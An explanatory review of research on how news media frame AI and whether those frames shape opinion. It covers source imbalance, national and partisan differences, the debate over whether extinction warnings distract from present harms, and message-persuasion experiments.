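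Counting stories by topic can miss references to catastrophe that appear only as comparisons. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by Magalhães and Smit of The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also treated AI's impact as unavoidable but left open what it would be. Magalhães argues that this framing served the interests of large technology companies. It may also discourage mobilisation, since readers who believe that nobody can stop AI have little reason to try to stop it.

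Coverage of AI became much more negative in 2026. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles published between January and June by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. The analysis was done for CARMA, a company that sells media analysis to communications departments. Negative coverage rose from 13% of the total in 2025 to 28%, while positive coverage fell from 57% to 47%. AI as a "productivity miracle" was still the most common of sixteen storylines, followed by the need for guardrails. "AI as an existential threat" was not in the top four. Loss of human oversight had been the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it. The sample ends before the autumn's warnings about rogue AI agents, so the existential threat storyline has probably become more common since.

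These proportions do not match what the public worries about. Environmental impact made up only 4% of the objections to AI that Sanchis counted, although most Americans in Annenberg's summer survey opposed having new data centres nearby. People may be learning about data centres from local papers, neighbours or their electricity bills. A sample of leading international outlets would miss all of these, along with much of social media.

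### Who gets quoted

Nielsen notes that a third of the sources in the 2018 British study came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Tech Policy Press found a larger imbalance in The New York Times's AI reporting, where 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Civil society organisations supplied 3.5% of the people mentioned, and the newspaper tended to present critics from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians.

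Executives still dominated the commentary in 2026. Among the main groups of commentators in Sanchis's sample, chief executives made up 30% and other senior executives 25%, compared with 14% for academics, 3% for charities and think tanks, and 1% for unions. Not all of the executives were optimistic about AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and was the third most prominent individual after Elon Musk and Sam Altman, used some of that attention to warn of catastrophic risks and the effect of AI on jobs.

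The tone of coverage varies with its sources. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of those in which no such person appeared. Activists appeared in just eight articles, seven of which mainly emphasised drawbacks.

The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because the story may determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter writing about a new product will naturally call the company that makes it, while a reporter investigating a wrongful arrest will call somebody else. Journalists can also disagree with the people they quote. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 38% in The New York Times still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

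### Differences between countries and parties

North American news about AI is more negative than news about AI elsewhere, but so is North American news about other subjects. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They also took 4,000 articles on other subjects from the same outlets. Two language models assessed the tone of each article and labelled the moral of its story with words such as "risk" or "progress".

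About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But the North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often (41%). Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI coverage than elsewhere, but adjusting for tone reduced the gap to 5.0 points.

That adjustment may remove part of the difference the researchers wanted to measure, since an article can be negative *because* it is about a danger from AI. The comparison with other subjects avoids this problem, so it is better evidence. Both comparisons are limited, however, because English-language papers in China or the Middle East may differ a good deal from what most people there read.

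Allaham and colleagues found that the harms journalists report vary by country. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of South African articles that reported a harm, but only 25% of Israeli ones. Israel had the highest share for discrimination and toxic content, at 26%, and India the lowest, at 16%.

They also divided American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

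| Harm reported | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets reported more on discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but the two sides were often writing about different victims. Right-wing outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour and that faulty facial recognition had led to the arrest of a pregnant woman, Porcha Woodruff. The codebook puts all of these stories in one category, but a campaigner would be wrong to treat "bias" as a shared concern.

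On AI safety, right-wing outlets also focused on loss of control and human extinction, while left-wing outlets focused on unreliable systems. This contrast is based on examples rather than a count, and the right-wing group was small, at roughly 460 articles. Coverage did not change steadily from left to right, as centre-right outlets gave the most space to social, economic and environmental harms (40.2%).

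In Vicsek and colleagues' study, benefits dominated in 58% of The Wall Street Journal's AI articles, compared with 29% of The Washington Post's. The Journal leans further right than the Post, but it is also a business newspaper, and three newspapers are too few to tell whether its politics or its business focus explains the difference.

### Films and metaphors

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, examined 300 fiction and nonfiction works and found four recurring hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their humanity, and they hope for a life without work but fear becoming obsolete. They also hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing one another, and they hope for power over their enemies but fear that the machines will turn on them. Only the last fear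 resembles the extinction frame. The fears of obsolescence and of people no longer needing one another are closer to what people now tell pollsters about jobs and relationships.

Few people mention films when asked about AI. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a general answer about technology, most often robots. Science fiction came up in 11% of answers, and 35 people, or about 2%, named the Terminator films or Skynet, the films' computer system that tries to wipe out humanity. Another 56 people, about 3%, mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world.

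People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention science fiction, but they were no more likely to describe AI as a danger, and their viewing did not predict a change in their support for AI six months later. Frequent viewers became more supportive if they also followed technology news, and less supportive if they often talked about technology with friends and family. These interactions explained less than 1% of the variation in later attitudes, so films do not seem to have had much influence on adults over half a year. A survey like this cannot rule out a slower effect. For example, nearly everyone, fan or not, may have learned what a dangerous AI looks like from a lifetime of films.

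ChatGPT let people describe AI from their own experience. In *From Tools to Thieves*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over twelve months and grouped them into 20 main types. Over that time, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer on the researchers' measures. They also predicted how far people trusted AI and were willing to use it. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since someone who enjoys using a chatbot may well start calling it a friend. The experiment by Hou and colleagues also suggests that human-like wording does little by itself to change opinions.

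### Do audiences take the stories up?

In 2020, the public's own descriptions of AI did not match the balance of news coverage, which suggests that audiences did not simply absorb it. Brewer and colleagues found that 55% of news coverage during their study presented AI as social progress and 33% presented it as a "Pandora's box" of uncontrollable dangers. Among the public, 13% of answers used the Pandora's box frame and 9% used the progress frame. People who followed technology news more often were more likely to use either frame, so the news may have given them ways to talk about AI without determining which they preferred.

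The same study offers some evidence that news affects attitudes. The researchers interviewed 1,205 respondents again about six months later. After controlling for earlier attitudes, they found that people who followed technology news nearly every day had become more supportive of AI than those who rarely did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The researchers attribute this to positive coverage, but the survey did not record what people had read. Technology enthusiasts also choose to read technology news, and they might have warmed to AI anyway.

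Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, came closer to a real test by combining a survey with a content analysis. They questioned a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023, and collected 2,056 articles that mentioned it from the country's main news outlets over the same months. A language model rated each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. For every respondent, the researchers then calculated an exposure score:

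exposure to tone = sum over all outlets of (days per week the person uses the outlet × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone)

Suppose somebody reads a newspaper five days a week and visits a news site two days a week. In the past month, the newspaper ran 10 articles with an average tone of +0.2, and the site ran 20 with an average tone of −0.1. The person's score is 5 × 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 20 × (−0.1) = 6, which is mildly positive. The researchers used articles from the four weeks before each survey so that the coverage came before the opinions.

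News coverage helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. Among respondents who had not yet heard of it, the predicted share who would learn of it by the next survey was 45% for those with low exposure to ChatGPT articles and 54% for those with high exposure (one standard deviation below and above the average). But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse, and strongly worded coverage did not change how large an impact they expected.

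This is the best evidence here that news can direct attention without changing opinions, but it has two important limits. The exposure score is a rough guess, because the researchers knew which newspapers people read but not which articles, and errors of this kind tend to hide real effects. The study also covers a year without panic, in which the overall tone of Dutch coverage was stable and respondents became slightly more positive about ChatGPT. A study of 2026, when coverage became much darker, might have different results. Hearing of ChatGPT is also only a first step towards agenda-setting in the full sense, which would require people to rank AI higher among the issues they care about.

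Comparing national trends is even less conclusive. Sanchis reports that public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% between 2025 and 2026 in a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries. In one passage, Sanchis links the rise to news stories presenting AI as a trusted partner. In another, Sanchis notes that signals of trust in the media declined over the same period and suggests that people were relying on their own experience of AI instead. With only two readings, the data fit either explanation. In the United States, Pew's measure of concern jumped between 2022 and 2023 as coverage surged, but that was also when millions of people first tried a chatbot.

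*In AI We Trust* (2025) used a national survey of American adults and found that the link between people's media use and their trust in those who manage AI differed between liberals and conservatives. This is a correlation. People may pick outlets that suit their existing views, or the same story may affect the two groups differently.

The case for agenda-setting is more plausible than the case for framing, but still incomplete. The rise in searches for "AI regulation" after news stories about chatbots and suicide fits the idea that coverage directs attention. The small amount of coverage may also help explain why AI ranked so low among the problems people named in 2025. According to *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a set of notes on research by Nguyen, articles about AI made up a small but growing share of the news, at 0.9% of The New York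 Times's output. To find out whether more coverage would raise AI's rank, researchers would need to track both monthly in the same population, over a year in which the amount of coverage changed.

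## Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

In 2023, after prominent scientists and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction, other researchers objected that such warnings distracted people from existing harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects several of these objections. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, saw talk of extinction as a diversion used by people who were investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific American*. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

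The argument that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms doesn't assume bad faith. Attention, money and legislative time are limited, and a warning of extinction is more dramatic than a report about a biased hiring tool. Many of the people who give such warnings run AI companies, and the warnings also bring them into policy discussions as experts. The discussion then moves to systems that don't exist yet, and rules for those systems cost the companies little today, while people whom AI has already harmed wait longer for help. *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. We can, but a committee that does still has limited time for hearings.

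The argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms has three versions, and any of them could be true without the others. Members of the public might worry less about present harms after hearing the warnings. Journalists might write fewer stories about those harms. Legislators might devote less time and money to present harms, even if voters remained just as worried.

### Three experiments on the public

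In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim as it applies to the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology but were not random samples of either country.

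Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the style would be similar across groups.

In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi call this "capability", but they realised the question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In May they instead asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

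The table compares the group that read about catastrophe with the control group. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published effects and P values. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of tests, since Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

| Belief | Experiment and scale | Effect | 95% interval | Adjusted P |
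|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48* | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause catastrophe | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42* | 0.01 |
| AI can cause catastrophe | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31* | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause present harms | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
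| AI can cause present harms | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Present harms are likely | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13* | 0.051 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

*The published P value is 0.00, so the true interval may be narrower.

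The headlines about catastrophe made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not make people less likely to believe that AI could cause present harms, and in February they clearly increased that belief. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, but most are too uncertain to show that the two kinds of concern rise together.

The exception came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, perhaps because a biased algorithm looks less serious next to the end of humanity. The fall did not recur in June, and a simple average of the two results is about −0.16, which is not clearly different from zero. But the two experiments differed in ways that might matter. Half of the May participants were British, and each person in May rated one randomly chosen present harm, while each person in June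 rated all of them.

In June, all four groups rated present harms above catastrophe on capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally on impact. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying respondents were "much more worried" about present risks, but none of the three questions asked how worried people were. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the study, points out that the ratings may show only that people consider catastrophe less likely. A parent can think a kidnapping is far less likely than a cold and still worry about it more.

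### Could the study have missed a small effect?

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to find one. A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the extra 0.84 puts 80% of estimates above it).

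The P values for the June ratings of present harms, which used a ten-point scale, imply standard errors between 0.13 and 0.15. If the headlines had lowered a rating by about 0.4 points, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall of 0.2 points, the chance would have been only about 30%. These figures ignore the adjustment for multiple tests, which would make detection less likely.

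The intervals are more informative because they show which effects remain plausible. The lowest value in any of the June intervals for present harms is −0.18 on a scale from 1 to 10, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. A small one is still possible. The headlines raised the belief that AI could cause catastrophe by only 0.31 points on the same kind of scale, so a fall of 0.18 in the perceived impact of present harms would be more than half the size of that increase.

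### What five headlines cannot show

Participants read the headlines once and answered questions in the same survey, so the experiments did not measure the effect of repeated warnings. The control group had also lived through the warnings of 2023. If those warnings had already distracted the public, all the participants would have been affected before the experiments began, and five more headlines might have made little difference.

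Participants also rated each harm separately, so the ratings did not require them to put one harm ahead of another. Hoes and Gilardi included ranking tasks in the first two experiments, but their conclusion about distraction rests on the separate ratings. Hoes's summary is suitably cautious in saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

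No direct replication or published rebuttal seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still describes the wider question as contested. It accepts the experiments as evidence that warnings of extinction do not distract individuals, but notes that they do not settle whether the warnings divert funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

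Research on other threats suggests that worry and attention should be measured separately. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat reduces their worry about older ones. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested this in the United States, Italy and China during the COVID-19 pandemic. They tracked people's self-reported worry and attention, as well as attention to threats on Twitter and in the news. As COVID-19 drew more worry and attention, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

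*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) likewise found little sign of falling concern about climate change among 1,858 British residents surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites other studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts.

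Worry may even spread from one threat to another, which psychologists call affect generalisation. This seems more likely for two dangers from AI than for a virus and a warming climate, because anyone who distrusts the technology has a reason to fear both. Limited attention matters more for the other two versions of the distraction argument. If AI resembles the pandemic case, people could stay just as worried about biased algorithms while newspapers and parliaments spent less time on them.

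### News space and funding

In the studies that counted it, extinction took up only a small share of AI news, so it cannot have displaced most coverage of present harms. It could still have displaced some, although a dramatic warning might instead lead editors to commission more AI stories of every kind, including ones about present harms. To find out, researchers would need to compare how many stories about present harms appeared in similar periods with more and fewer warnings of extinction. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

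Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving funding. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper is not a neutral assessment. The evidence suggests that interest and funding did not collapse, but it cannot show whether either would have grown faster without the warnings, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to AI in general at the same time.

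### What legislators did

Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that warnings of extinction have displaced policies on present harms in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023 fits the distraction argument better, because it emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers. That is reasonable, but the summit could still have drawn attention away from other issues.

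Extinction was almost absent from the reports of American state AI committees. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 reports that these committees had published. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of the reports, and false or misleading information in 44%. None discussed the risk that AI might pursue its own goals in conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48% of the research papers that the study used for comparison. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in about one report in six, compared with 57% of the papers. These counts show what committees mentioned, not what they spent money on, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction dominated state policy.

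*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in the spring of 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. The two surveys happened to span the warnings of 2023. Across both years, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected it to increase misinformation. The effects they expected did not change significantly between the two years, but support for regulation rose. ChatGPT also came out between the surveys and could have raised concern about present harms enough to hide a distraction effect.

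Promises may distract legislators more than warnings do. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where most of the witnesses came from the technology industry. The dominant ideas were that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were advancing the national interest. When Senator Richard Blumenthal brought up the experts' call for a pause, he said he did not think it would happen. Leach argues that the promised benefits drew attention away from current harms. This is one researcher's critical reading of the transcripts, but Migineishvili and colleagues also found that the state reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks.

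The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said that he was wrong. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he says he thinks the evidence has gone against it, both for individual opinion and for the coalitions that lobby for policy. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have repeatedly benefited from each other's work since the 2023 executive order, despite being generally unwilling to cooperate. The British House of Lords, however, called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

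Given the American evidence, warnings of extinction are unlikely to have diverted policy wholesale from present harms. A smaller diversion is harder to rule out, because nobody can observe which bills would have passed without the warnings. There are also some real trade-offs. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that removing biased or toxic material from training data might help with present harms but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator with a limited budget may have to choose between the two aims.

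### Do present harms crowd out worry about catastrophe?

Attention to present harms could also distract people from the risk of extinction. The post that quotes Narayanan claims that campaigns about AI ethics have already had this effect in Washington by making the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that warnings of extinction became harder to raise. The post offers no data for this. One of its readers argues separately that people who see bias or job loss as the real problem may draw money and talent away from preventing catastrophe. The same reader notes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding does not settle the matter, since warnings of extinction could leave concern about present harms intact even if warnings about present harms reduced concern about extinction.

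Nobody seems to have published a test of whether warnings about present harms distract people from the risk of extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi already have most of the data needed. One of their groups read only about present harms, and in June all participants also rated the risk of catastrophe. Their article focuses on the effects of the extinction headlines, but the data are public, so other researchers could compare that group's catastrophe ratings with the control group's.

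## How far does one message change opinion, and does the change last?

People who have just read an article about AI often answer questions about it differently. A 2025 study in Science Communication, funded by Georgia State University, measured this difference in May 2024 in a panel of 3,165 Americans matched to the census. Everyone first read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group then went straight to the questions, while a second group read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits and a third read a 405-word one on its risks. Both articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, the benefits article described AI giving students personalised lessons, while the risks article described students who stopped learning to write and spent more time with devices than with teachers.

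The risk article lowered expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefit article raised them by 0.40. Support for developing AI further fell by 0.67 points among people who read the risk article and rose by 0.24 among those who read the benefit article. (The researchers report the same two numbers for a separate question on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so one pair may be a copying error.) The risk article also made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI, and less likely to believe that science can solve almost any problem. The benefit article had no clear effect on either view.

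An earlier experiment with one-sentence messages found much smaller effects. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A full article gives readers more reasons to change their minds, which probably explains some of the difference. The risk article combined machine errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and worse schooling, so we can't tell which of these worried people. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they had read.

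### Is bad news more persuasive?

Brodeur and colleagues also found that bad news changed beliefs more than good news did. Their 2,142 participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5, which is slightly optimistic. A text about AI saving energy raised the rating by 20.5 points, while a text about AI using as much energy as whole countries lowered it by 29.4.

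The table shows each effect as a percentage of the scale's full range so that the two experiments can be compared. The first row covers AI's general impact in the Georgia State experiment and its environmental impact in the other.

| Outcome | Benefit article (Georgia State) | Risk article (Georgia State) | Positive text (Brodeur and colleagues) | Negative text (Brodeur and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
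| Expected impact of AI | +7% | −13% | +10% | −15% |
| Support for regulating AI | no clear effect | +4% | −2% | +3% |

Beliefs about AI changed several times as much as opinions about regulation. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five headlines about catastrophe raised belief in a possible catastrophe by 6–7% of a five-point scale, which is in the same range.

The effects on support for regulation are also less certain than those on beliefs. Brodeur and colleagues report in their abstract that the positive text lowered support, but the combined result misses the usual 5% threshold (P = 0.069). The negative text's effect passes it (P = 0.027). Both P values come from one-sided tests, which count only changes in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would roughly double the negative text's P value to 0.054, just above the threshold.

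The positive text had a larger effect than the negative text on some other questions. It raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points on the 200-point scale, while the negative text lowered it by 6.3. It also made people keener on AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, while the negative text had no clear effect on attitudes to any of them. But the negative text lowered people's intention to use AI in future by 9.3 points, and the positive text did not raise it.

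The most likely explanation is that each text mainly changed the opinions closest to its subject. The positive text described energy savings in buildings, which is also the argument for a smart thermostat. The negative text was about AI in general, and it made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. A campaigner who talks only about electricity could therefore increase wider fears of AI. Raising wider hopes with good news would be harder, since the positive text did not make people more hopeful about AI's effect on humanity.

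Even so, a message can fail to change opinion on its own subject. The warnings of catastrophe that Hou and colleagues tested worsened readers' overall view of AI, but readers' answers about humans losing control of it gave no clear evidence of a change in either direction. The questions about control asked before the reading differed from those asked after it, which may have hidden a change.

### One victim or many

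People respond more strongly to one named child than to a million hungry ones, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. An honours thesis tested whether this effect applies to AI risks, with 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story described a single victim, and the other used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

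Concern rose after every story, and rose more when the story had an identifiable victim. The difference was 0.06 on the study's measure (P = 0.016), which is small on any ordinary rating scale. The kind of story therefore seems to matter much less than reading a warning at all. This comparison is rough because every participant read about a risk, and some of the rise may come from answering the same questions twice.

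The researchers also asked how vivid each story was and whether the risk seemed controllable. They used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through another variable and the part that does not. Of the 0.06, about 0.04 passed through vividness and almost nothing through control. The remaining 0.02 was not clearly different from zero. This fits the idea that victims worry people by making a risk easier to picture. It is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers randomly assigned the stories but not how vivid people found them. Someone already alarmed by a story may call it vivid for that reason.

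The extinction frame is at a disadvantage here because the harm it describes would fall on everyone and has not happened yet. But the most compelling story in the study was about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, and it was the only one set in an imagined future. The others came from news reports. A warning about catastrophe can therefore still focus on one person. One reader of the results objected that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also come to understand something true, and a vivid story can make an unlikely event feel likely.

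### Explanations and remedies

The FrameWorks Institute mostly reported effects on understanding. It wants people to see bias in AI as a matter of social justice, and it treats the fear that AI will take over as a misconception that hinders this. Its three survey experiments compared many messages, and in the second and third, roughly 225 people read each message.

Several explanations changed opinion modestly. Telling people that humans choose the data, design the system and interpret the results reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them that AI "amplifies" society's biases reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by 4 points. Comparing AI to an "echo" of society's biases had little effect on its own (1.8 points), but describing it as an echo of powerful people's interests raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 6.5 points.

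The institute recommends combining the echo with power, which is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The institute compared each message with the control group and published no direct comparison of the two echoes. With groups this small, chance could account for much of the 4.7-point gap between the two echoes.

In focus groups and interviews, FrameWorks Institute researchers described AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no consciousness. Participants who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured, and began to talk about it as something people could control. The institute counts this as a success, although it admits that the definition may also make AI sound objective and free of error. The definition is also a poor reason for reassurance, because a system doesn't need to be conscious to do a great deal of damage. Still, a single sentence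 about what AI is may weaken the extinction frame without mentioning extinction.

It remains unknown whether a warning about AI works better when it comes with a remedy. Research on health campaigns has long suggested that frightening people without telling them what to do can make them avoid the message. FrameWorks came close to testing this in its second survey, of 2,931 people. One message criticised companies for putting profit before the public, and two others added a description of a future with better data, public accountability and stricter rules. FrameWorks measured support for policies and confidence that society could reduce bias, but its published results cover only what people understood about AI.

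In focus groups reported in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to convince people that catastrophe is a risk before they propose rules. The finding does not show that mentioning the rules made anyone more worried.

### Who delivers the message

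Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger, telling half of the people who read a text that it came from a scientist and the other half that it came from a news outlet. The positive text raised optimism about the environment by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points from a scientist and 30.4 from the news. The messenger made a clear difference only to people's interest in AI-enabled fridges, and one such result among so many outcomes is what chance would produce. In an earlier British study of home heating that Brodeur and colleagues cite (Hafner and colleagues, 2019), four different messengers also did about equally well.

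The messenger may still matter. The journalists in the experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. No participant read the same text from an AI company, a trade union or a politician they disliked. People who distrust the speaker might well react differently. In focus groups, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals more than conservatives.

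### What happens when messages compete

Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, argued that one-sided experiments exaggerate how easily opinion moves, because people in a democratic debate normally hear the other side too. They asked Americans about government spending on the poor. Some heard that it would give poor people a chance to get ahead, some that it would mean higher taxes, and some heard both arguments. Either argument alone pulled people towards its side, including people whose general political principles pointed the other way. Those who heard both were more likely to choose the position that matched their principles.

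Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, found that whether competing frames cancel out depends largely on the strength of each frame, which they measured beforehand by asking other people how persuasive it was. In one experiment, participants considered a proposal to limit a city's growth. Protecting open space was a strong argument for the proposal, and economic cost was a strong argument against it. When participants heard two opposing strong frames, the effects largely offset each other. When they heard a strong frame and an opposing weak one, opinion moved towards the strong frame's side, even if the weak frame was repeated several times. A weak argument could even push people towards the other side.

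Their theory explains this in three steps. A consideration must first be available, meaning that the person already understands it. It must then be accessible, meaning that it comes to mind. Finally, if the person is motivated to think about it, perhaps by a rival argument, it must seem applicable to the question. A single message can therefore work just by bringing a consideration to mind, but competing messages make people judge whether it is a good reason.

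If the theory holds for AI, a warning's effect when read alone is a poor guide to its effect when read with a reply. Very few experiments have tested this. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people who read arguments that AI poses an existential risk. When counterarguments appeared alongside them, participants more often lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise it, and the average increase was 1.3%. The estimates also changed noticeably depending on whether people answered with a slider, buttons or a text box. A summary of one survey of this size is weak evidence, but the direction is what Chong and Druckman would predict if people found the counterarguments at least as strong as the arguments.

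### The race with China

The best-known reply to calls for AI regulation is that regulation would let China win. By 2025, politicians from both main American parties were using this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing that May in which the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race". The Democrat Maria Cantwell also said she wanted to win against China, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

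Voters seem less keen on the AI race with China than their politicians are. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In a poll from the month before, copyright protection and safeguards on AI were more popular than the view that American leadership in technology is important (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose jobs AI threatens, paid for the March poll.

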